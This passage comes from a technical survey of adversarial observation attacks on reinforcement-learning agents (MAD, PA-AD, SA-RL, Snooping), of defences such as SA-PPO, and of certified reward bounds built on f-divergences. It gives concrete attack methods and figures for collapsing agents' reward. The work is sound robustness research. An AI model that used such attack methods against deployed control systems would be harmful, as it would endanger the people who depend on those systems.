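PA-AD gave the lowest average agent score in all 13 tests. On Pong, it reduced the score from the maximum to the minimum with a budget of about a twentieth of one grey level. Storing the image in 8 bits would erase such a change, so the attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software.

MAD came close to PA-AD only on Seaquest against the A2C agent, where the budget was larger than in any other test. On Boxing, MAD had almost no effect. In 12 of the 13 tests, one gradient step of the best-action attack did more damage than ten steps of MAD. One likely reason is that MAD can raise KL by making the agent more confident in its usual action, while the best-action attack always works against that action.

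SA-RL did no visible damage in most of these tests, and MAD beat it in 12 of the 13. Sun and colleagues gave SA-RL and PA-AD the same number of training steps, but SA-RL had to learn to control every pixel and didn't find a good attack in that time. The true minimum-reward adversary is at least as strong as any other attack with the same budget, so the objective can't be the cause of SA-RL's failure.

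### When a weak adversary makes an agent look robust

An agent's reward under any attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case reward, because a better attack might reduce it further. A tester who used only SA-RL would have concluded that the A2C agent on Seaquest was perfectly robust, but PA-AD reduced its score from 1,752 to 4.

Some defended agents also kept most of their reward under other attacks but lost it under PA-AD. Zhang and colleagues' most robust Ant agent earned 5,359 without an attack and 3,765 under the strongest attack they tried. PA-AD later reduced this to 220 with the same budget. Another defence, SA-PPO, trains the agent to keep its action shift small. The SA-PPO agent for Ant earned 4,292 without an attack, 4,662 under MAD and −1,296 under PA-AD. MAD is a particularly weak test of this agent because SA-PPO training directly limits the quantity that MAD tries to maximise.

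SA-RL is also sensitive to its training settings. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations on Walker2d with a budget of 0.05. Only one produced an adversary that reduced the agent's reward to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to its usual 4,472. For PA-AD, about one combination in five reduced the reward below 2,000. Trying ten combinations at random would therefore give about a 5% chance of finding the strong SA-RL adversary and about an 89% chance of finding a strong PA-AD one.

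Rare rewards make the problem worse, because an adversary has little to learn from if the agent never fails. In MountainCar, an agent that never reaches the goal scores −200. After the same number of steps, SA-RL reduced the agent's score to −128 and PA-AD reduced it to −199.

A tester can sometimes detect a poorly trained adversary by running other attacks. RS reduced reward more than SA-RL on 5 of the 28 agents that Zhang and colleagues tested. Apart from chance variation between episodes, this would not happen if the SA-RL adversaries were optimal. They therefore judged each agent by the lowest reward under any of their attacks.

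### The cost of training an adversary

Sun and colleagues measured how long one adversary took to train on a single graphics card. The last two columns show those times multiplied by the number of adversaries in each search, using the lower figure of 100 for SA-RL.

| Attack | Walker2d | Ant | Full search, Walker2d | Full search, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-RL | 1.9 hours | 4.9 hours | 8 days | 20 days |
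| PA-AD | 1.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 3 days | 8 days |

Each Walker2d adversary trained for 2 million steps, so training 100 of them takes 200 million. Testing MAD over 50 episodes of at most 1,000 steps takes no more than 50,000 steps, at most 1/4,000 as many. After training, though, SA-RL needs less computation than MAD, because it passes each observation through a small network once, while MAD runs a new gradient search for each observation.

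The attacker also needs access to the agent's environment and rewards, which a company has when testing its own robot in simulation but an outsider may not. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *RAT* that requiring the agent's training reward is generally impractical, and that reward is too broad a target for many safety tests. For example, an attack that minimises a coin-collecting robot's reward may keep it away from the coins, when the tester wants to know whether an attacker could make it walk into a bomb.

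This method replaces the agent's reward with human judgements. People compare pairs of short recordings and choose the one closer to the behaviour they want to cause. The method fits a reward model to these choices and uses it to train an *intention policy* to behave that way. The adversary learns to minimise the KL divergence from the attacked policy to the intention policy, with extra weight on the states that matter most. Like the deceptive-policy attack, this method uses KL to steer the agent towards harmful behaviour, but it still requires an environment for training and people to make the comparisons.

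### Why KL attacks remain common

MAD needs only the agent's network and an observation, so it can attack a new agent immediately, whereas a trained adversary may need retraining whenever the agent changes. This matters when researchers have many agents to test. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method because results varied widely between training runs. They first ranked the agents using random noise, a critic-guided attack, MAD and RS, and then trained SA-RL adversaries only against the agent with median robustness. The initial attacks took less compute, which made the study feasible, although the median agent under them might not have been the median under SA-RL.

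An attacker who can't read the agent's network can still use KL. In the *Snooping* attack, which Zhang and colleagues also tested, the attacker records 100 episodes of the agent's behaviour, trains a network to imitate it, runs MAD on the imitation, and shows the resulting false observations to the real agent. None of these steps requires rewards. On HalfCheetah, the attack reduced the average reward to 1,637, compared with 1,836 for MAD with full access. On Ant, it was much weaker than MAD, reducing the reward to 3,668 compared with 1,759.

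A large action shift can also make an adversary effective early in its training. On Ant, Sun and colleagues found that PA-AD substantially reduced the agent's reward from the start of training, before the director had learned anything. They explain that the actor was already pushing the policy as far as it could, much as MAD does, while an untrained SA-RL adversary behaves like random noise.

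## Divergence in training, certificates and limits on the attacker

The search behind the MAD attack can also help defend an agent. Training that penalises the largest KL shift an attacker could cause makes the agent react less to false observations. Agents trained this way keep nearly all their reward under MAD, but some still lose most of it to a critic-guided attack. Researchers also use f-divergences to guarantee a minimum reward and to limit what an attacker may do. In those two uses, the divergence compares distributions of observations or of whole episodes, not the agent's action probabilities.

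### Training with a KL penalty

Zhang and colleagues based the penalty on their theorem that a small divergence in every state limits the loss of reward. Their version of PPO, called SA-PPO, adds this term to the loss that training minimises:

κ × average over visited states s of [ max over ŝ in B(s) of KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) ) ]

The weight κ balances robustness against ordinary performance, and Zhang and colleagues chose it from six values between 0.003 and 1. For each visited state, training has to find the permitted observation with the largest KL and then adjust the network's weights to reduce that KL. They tried two ways of finding the maximum:

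- *Gradient search* takes ten noisy steps from the true observation, as MAD does. It may miss the largest KL, so it gives only a lower limit on the maximum.
- *Convex relaxation* replaces each nonlinear unit in the network with simpler bounds that enclose it, then passes the whole set of permitted observations through the network at once. This gives an upper limit on KL for every permitted observation, including those that no search would find.

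Training that lowers the upper limit also guarantees a low maximum. In both versions, the budget grows from zero to its full size over the first three quarters of training.

An agent could also lower the penalty without becoming steadier. For a Gaussian policy whose covariance doesn't depend on the observation, doubling every standard deviation cuts KL to a quarter even if the mean torques move as far as before. Zhang and colleagues write the penalty in their main text as a function of the network that computes the means, which would prevent this shortcut, but in their pseudocode they write it as a function of all the policy's parameters, which would allow it.

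The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes. The attack budgets are the same as for the undefended agents, 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid and 0.05 for Walker2d. RS is the critic-guided attack that learns its own estimate of action value.

| Robot | Training | No attack | MAD | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ordinary PPO | 3,168 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO, gradient search | 3,523 | 2,997 | 1,403 |
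| Hopper | SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 3,704 | 3,443 | 1,236 |
| Walker2d | ordinary PPO | 4,620 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO, gradient search | 4,912 | 4,756 | 2,606 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 4,487 | 4,343 | 2,168 |
| Humanoid | ordinary PPO | 5,271 | 1,140 | 1,036 |
| Humanoid | SA-PPO, gradient search | 6,624 | 6,586 | 6,201 |
| Humanoid | SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 6,401 | 6,380 | 4,707 |

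The penalty made all three robots more robust under both attacks, except for Walker2d under MAD, an attack that had barely harmed the undefended agent. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times per robot, and most SA-PPO agents kept more reward than ordinary agents under the strongest attack the researchers tried. The penalty also raised Humanoid's reward without an attack.

### Testing with the measure used in training

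The measured improvement depends heavily on which attack is used. On Hopper, the undefended agent lost 52% of its reward under MAD and 75% under RS. The agent trained with convex relaxation lost only 7% under MAD but 67% under RS, so a tester who used only MAD would wrongly conclude that training had fixed most of the problem. On Walker2d, the agent trained with convex relaxation lost 3% under MAD and 52% under RS.

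MAD makes the agent look more robust than it is, as it did with the SA-PPO agent for Ant that collapsed under PA-AD, because it tries to maximise the same quantity that training has minimised. RS directs the remaining shifts to where they do most harm. If a small push in one direction at every step makes a robot fall, halving the largest possible push may only delay the fall.

This problem also affects other measures of action shift. For DDPG agents, Zhang and colleagues penalised the largest Euclidean distance between the clean and perturbed torques, the same distance that MAD maximises for them. On Hopper, a DDPG agent trained with this penalty, using convex relaxation, lost 5% of its reward under MAD but 60% under RS.

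Critic-guided training can also leave an agent vulnerable to other attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained some DDPG agents by applying an earlier critic-guided attack at half the training steps. One of these agents, trained to balance an inverted pendulum, scored the full 1,000 points without an attack. It scored 703 under the kind of attack used in training, but only 238 under MAD and 39 under RS. A fair test therefore needs at least one attack whose objective was not used in training.

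Attacking PPO agents during training worked even worse. The Hopper agent that trained under attack for half its steps earned a reward of only 174 without an attack, and the one that trained under attack for every step earned 6. These agents had hardly learned to walk, so their small losses under attack are not evidence of robustness.

### What a certified limit on KL guarantees

Convex relaxation gives a *certificate*, a proven limit that holds for every permitted observation, whereas MAD relies on a search that can fail. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' certified upper limits on forward KL for ordinary PPO and for SA-PPO with convex relaxation. The last column is the share of reward that the SA-PPO agent in the previous table lost under RS.

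| Robot | KL limit, ordinary PPO | KL limit, SA-PPO | Reward lost under RS, SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 32.16 | 0.123 | 67% |
| Walker2d | 31.56 | 0.098 | 52% |
| Humanoid | 925,140 | 3.529 | 26% |

Training reduced the limits by factors of about 260 to 260,000. The undefended Humanoid agent's limit would allow its mean torques to move by about 1,360 standard deviations, so it probably reflects a very loose relaxation more than the effect of a real attack. Zhang and colleagues used a tighter relaxation for the ordinary agents than for the SA-PPO agents, so the comparison, if anything, understates the improvement.

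However, among the SA-PPO agents, Humanoid had the highest certified KL but lost the smallest share of its reward. Its limit is 36 times Walker2d's, but it lost only half as large a share under RS. The limits for different robots aren't equally tight and Walker2d had a smaller budget, so three robots can't establish a trend. Still, a tester couldn't have used these limits to rank the agents by robustness.

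The contrast is even sharper for the DDPG agents trained with the Euclidean penalty. Convex relaxation gave an average limit of 0.050 on the change in Hopper's torques and 0.787 on the change in the inverted pendulum's single control, where each control runs from −1 to 1. Hopper lost about 60% of its reward under the strongest attack, but the pendulum lost nothing under any of the five attacks. The pendulum can apparently recover from large, brief errors, while a small error at the wrong moment can make Hopper fall.

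The certified KL limits are also too high for the theorem behind the penalty. Walker2d's limit is 0.098, nearly 500 times the value of about 0.0002 that the theorem requires at a discount factor of 0.99. Zhang and colleagues conclude that certifying total reward is still difficult, because one can't derive a limit on the change in reward from a limit on the change in an action without also knowing how the environment responds.

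Discrete actions sometimes make it possible to avoid this problem. An attack on a deep Q-network matters only if it changes which action has the highest estimated value. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained such agents to keep the usual action's value above that of every alternative for all permitted observations. If convex relaxation proves that this holds at a given step, the attack has no effect on that step.

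On Pong and Freeway, they certified every action in their test episodes, so they could also guarantee the score for those starting conditions. On RoadRunner, they certified only 47.5% of the actions, but attacks with 10 and 50 gradient steps didn't lower the score, so an uncertified action may still be safe. To guarantee the score anyway, a tester would have to follow every possible sequence of actions, which takes up to mⁿ runs for n uncertified steps with m possible actions at each (the paper has nᵐ, which must be a misprint). Twenty uncertified steps with two possible actions at each could require more than a million runs.

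### Average errors and worst-case errors

The theorem needs the largest divergence over all states, but the SA-PPO penalty averages over the states that the agent visits. Suppose the largest KL is 5 in one visited state out of a hundred and 0.01 in the others. The average is only 0.06, yet an attack in that one state might be enough to make the robot fall.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that averaging also explains why ordinary training produces fragile agents. They consider a family of error measures in which a number between 1 and infinity determines how to combine the errors in different states. A value of 1 gives the average error, and infinity gives the largest error in any state. They say that conventional training of deep Q-networks and PPO agents corresponds to a value of 1, but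 that robustness requires infinity. The measures for PPO can use any f-divergence, so replacing KL with another f-divergence wouldn't solve the problem.

An agent's average total variation from the correct policy can be small even when an attacker can make it fail at every step. Suppose an agent reads one sensor, with values from 0 to 1, and should take the same action at every reading. After training, it takes the wrong action in ten bands, each 0.001 wide and centred on 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If all readings are equally common, the agent is wrong 1% of the time, and its average total variation is 0.01. But every reading is within 0.05 of the centre of a band, so an attacker who can shift readings by up to 0.05 can make the agent take the wrong action at every step. The largest total variation at any reading is 1, which reveals the weakness.

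Li, Zhang and colleagues also prove that robustness and ordinary performance don't have to conflict. If the attacker can only use false observations that have the same best action as the true state, the best policy without an attack is also the best policy under attack. In the three-state example of 2020, the ordinary best policy earned nothing under attack, but that adversary could swap states that required different actions.

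Whether the result applies in practice depends on how often an attacker can break the restriction. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that almost no states in complex tasks are exceptions, and they support this with attacks on trained agents. But even a small share could matter if an attacker can steer the agent towards them. The theory also assumes a finite number of actions. For a robot with continuous torques, almost any change in the tilt reading slightly changes the ideal torque, so the restriction, taken literally, would rule out nearly every attack.

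The largest error over all states is hard to compute, so they train on approximations to it. They report that the resulting methods, CAR-DQN and CAR-PPO, improved performance on Atari games and simulated robots, both with and without an attack.

### Guaranteed reward from f-divergences

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) certifies the reward itself by comparing whole episodes instead of single actions. The method applies to *smoothed* agents, which add fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before choosing an action. Without an attack, the noisy observation comes from a bell curve centred on the true state s, and an attack moves the centre to s + δ. The two bell curves overlap, so the attack changes only how likely each noisy observation is, and the agent responds to any particular one as before.

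Let p be the distribution of clean episodes and q the distribution of attacked ones. The certificate then takes three steps:

1. Calculate the largest f-divergence ρ between q and p that the attacker's budget allows, given the amount of noise.
2. Run the smoothed agent without an attack many times and record the total reward J of each episode.
3. Find the lowest average reward of any distribution q whose divergence from p is at most ρ.

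The last step involves infinitely many distributions, but convex duality reduces it to a search over two numbers, ν and t:

guaranteed reward = max over ν > 0 and t of ν [ t − ρ − E f*( t − J/ν ) ]

Here f*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) over all x ≥ 0. The average E is over clean episodes, so the tester never has to run an attack or look inside the agent's network. The search may allow some distributions that a real attacker could not produce, in which case the true worst-case reward is higher than the guarantee.

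Mu and colleagues choose ν and t using 1,000 episodes, then estimate the average from 10,000 new ones. They allow for a sampling error of about 1.6% of the range of f*, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

Total variation gives the simplest certificate. For noise with standard deviation σ and an attack of Euclidean size ε, the total variation distance is 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The expected reward can fall by at most this distance times the range of possible rewards. Mu and colleagues print a different formula, which can't be right because it gives 0.32 instead of 0 when the attacker's budget is zero. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) prove the correct version in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*.

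The total variation certificate also requires knowing the lowest reward any episode could earn. If a tester uses the lowest reward in the sample instead, the guarantee may be too high, because the sample may not include a rarer and worse episode.

For attacks with a Euclidean budget, both papers use the *hockey-stick divergence*. For λ ≥ 1, it is

Σ max( q − λp, 0 )

The hockey-stick divergence counts only the probability by which q exceeds λ times p. When λ = 1, it equals total variation. Mu and colleagues tune λ to get the best guarantee.

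The choice of divergence affects the guaranteed reward, even though every f-divergence between these two bell curves depends only on ε/σ. Suppose a smoothed agent earns 200 in 95% of its clean episodes and 0 in the rest, for an average of 190. Suppose also that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows the reward that each divergence guarantees, ignoring sampling error. KL is measured here from attacked to clean episodes.

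| Attacker's total budget | Total variation | KL | Hockey-stick, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 170 | 177 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 151 | 162 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 113 | 124 | 148 |
| 0.4 | 53 | 36 | 72 |

The hockey-stick divergence gives the best guarantee at every budget. KL gives a better guarantee than total variation at small budgets but a worse one at a budget of 0.4. Each divergence allows a different set of distributions, and the guarantee has to cover the worst distribution in the set.

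### What the reward certificates assume

These guarantees are much stronger than the theorem behind MAD. A total variation of 0.1 between whole episodes can lower the agent's expected reward by at most a tenth of the range of rewards, because it includes every later consequence of the attack. The same total variation between action distributions can recur at every step, so the MAD theorem multiplies it by a large constant.

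The drawback is that the budget covers the whole episode. On Walker2d, an attacker who changes all 17 sensor readings by 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps makes a total change of Euclidean size 6.5. Keeping total variation between episodes down to 0.2 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 13, which would leave the robot almost no usable information because the normalised readings typically vary by about 1. The certificates are therefore of little use against attackers as powerful as those in the MAD experiments.

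Both papers also calculate ρ as if the attacker used the whole budget on the first observation. Li, Panda and Xiang justify this by saying that an early error affects everything afterwards, which isn't convincing by itself, since a later error could easily do more harm. Kumar, Levine and Feizi gave a better reason in 2021. They showed that, for Gaussian noise and a Euclidean budget, any attack can be converted into one that uses the whole budget at the start, without weakening the certificate.

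For KL, a short calculation leads to the same conclusion. The KL divergence between two distributions of episodes is the sum of the average divergences at each step. The environment and the policy respond identically in both cases, so only the shifted observations contribute:

KL(q ‖ p) = E Σₜ ‖δₜ‖² / (2σ²) ≤ ε² / (2σ²)

The average is over attacked episodes, and the attacker may choose each δₜ after seeing what has happened so far. The bound on the right equals the KL divergence for an attack that uses its whole budget at once, so the attacker can't achieve a larger divergence by waiting.

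Mu and colleagues compared their certificates with Kumar and colleagues' method, mainly on CartPole and the Atari game Freeway. As the attack budget grew, Mu's certificates guaranteed more reward than Kumar's, especially on Freeway, although the advantage shrank with more noise. Computing each of Mu's certificates took 0.016 seconds on CartPole, compared with 0.039 for Kumar's, and both took about 0.03 seconds on Freeway. More noise made the agents more robust, but too much lowered their reward.

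### Certificates for risk-averse agents

An average reward can hide rare disasters, so Li, Panda and Xiang extended the method to a measure that gives more weight to bad episodes:

U = (1/β) log E exp(βJ), with β < 0

For β close to zero, this is approximately the average reward minus |β|/2 times its variance. A more negative β means stronger risk aversion. Li, Panda and Xiang set β separately for training and testing to see which kind of training gives the best guarantee.

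On Lunar Lander, where an agent must land a spacecraft, risk-averse training generally gave higher guarantees than ordinary training, even when the test used the average reward. The guarantees rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The improvement was clearest at large budgets. Results on CartPole were similar.

A third task helps explain the rise and fall. An operator watches a machine whose wear runs from 0 to 10 and decides at each step whether to service it. A service costs 2, but wear of 9 forces a repair that costs 5. The best policy is to service the machine once wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. A false reading is then less likely to stop the operator from servicing a badly worn machine. When β is too negative, the operator services the machine so early that the extra cost outweighs the benefit.

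There is also a direct mathematical link between risk aversion and KL. For any negative β,

U = min over q of [ E_q J + KL(q ‖ p) / |β| ]

where E_q J is the average reward when episodes follow q. A risk-averse agent therefore acts as if an adversary could change the distribution of episodes but had to pay for the change in KL. The guaranteed reward under a KL limit ρ is the largest value of U − ρ/|β| over all negative β, so training that raises U can also raise the guarantee.

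In the example with rewards of 200 and 0, scaled to a maximum of 1, the β that gives the best KL guarantee is about −0.9 for a budget of 0.05 and −2.4 for a budget of 0.2. This fits the finding that risk aversion helps more at larger budgets, but it can't fully explain that finding because Li, Panda and Xiang's certificates use total variation and the hockey-stick divergence instead of KL.

Their largest budgets are also a narrow test of robustness. On Lunar Lander, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the budgets went up to 1. Total variation passes 0.99 at a budget of about 0.26, and above that the guarantee is close to the lowest reward in any episode. An agent can therefore score well at large budgets just by avoiding terrible episodes, which risk-averse training encourages.

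### Keeping the attacker close to ordinary noise

Nakanishi and colleagues' 2024 method uses an f-divergence to keep the attacker's false observations close to a prior distribution, such as ordinary sensor noise. Unlike a norm budget, this limit allows any observation that could occur naturally, but the penalty is larger when the attacker shows rare ones often.

With KL, the best attack has a simple formula. Write Q̄(ŝ) for the agent's expected action value when it sees ŝ, p(ŝ) for the prior probability of ŝ, and λ for the price of each unit of KL. The attacker who minimises expected value plus λ times KL shows ŝ with a probability proportional to

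p(ŝ) exp( −Q̄(ŝ)/λ )

Suppose a sensor is correct 90% of the time, slightly wrong 9% of the time and badly wrong 1% of the time, and these readings lead to actions worth 10, 8 and 0.

| Attacker | Correct | Slightly wrong | Badly wrong | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary noise | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9.72 |
| KL price λ = 5 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 9.09 |
| KL price λ = 2 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 4.17 |
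| Norm budget that allows all three | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that trains against the norm-limited attacker prepares for a sensor that is always badly wrong. If the attacker instead faces a high penalty on KL divergence, the agent prepares for a sensor that fails somewhat more often than usual, which may be closer to the conditions it will face. The penalty also makes the attack vary smoothly with the estimated action values, so a small error in those estimates changes the attack only slightly.

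This divergence compares observations, whereas MAD's compares actions, and the two can differ greatly. An attacker can replace a common reading with a rare one that leads to the same action, which changes the observations a lot without changing behaviour. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between actions can't exceed the divergence between observations if both use the same f-divergence and compare the attacked agent with one under ordinary noise.

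### Limiting the attacker by the reward it leaves

The harm an attacker can do varies from state to state, but neither a norm budget nor a divergence limit accounts for this. In training, a fixed budget may therefore make the attack too weak in some states and so strong in others that the agent can learn little. This is one possible reason Zhang and colleagues' PPO agents learned so poorly when trained under constant attack.

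Reward-preserving attacks, introduced in January 2026, set the attacker's strength by the share of achievable return that the agent can still earn. Suppose the attacker must leave the agent 80% of a possible return of 100. The attacker may use a perturbation larger than 0.1 if 0.1 would still let the agent earn 90, but must use a smaller one if 0.1 would limit the agent to 30. The permitted input change and action shift can therefore both vary from state to state.

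This kind of limit belongs with the minimum-reward measures because it requires estimating what the agent could still earn under attack. A poor estimate would let the attacker do too much or too little, just as a poor critic misdirects a critic-guided attack. A divergence limit avoids that problem but needs a realistic prior. If the prior gives zero probability to a type of sensor failure, an attacker under a KL limit can never produce it, so the agent gets no practice handling it.
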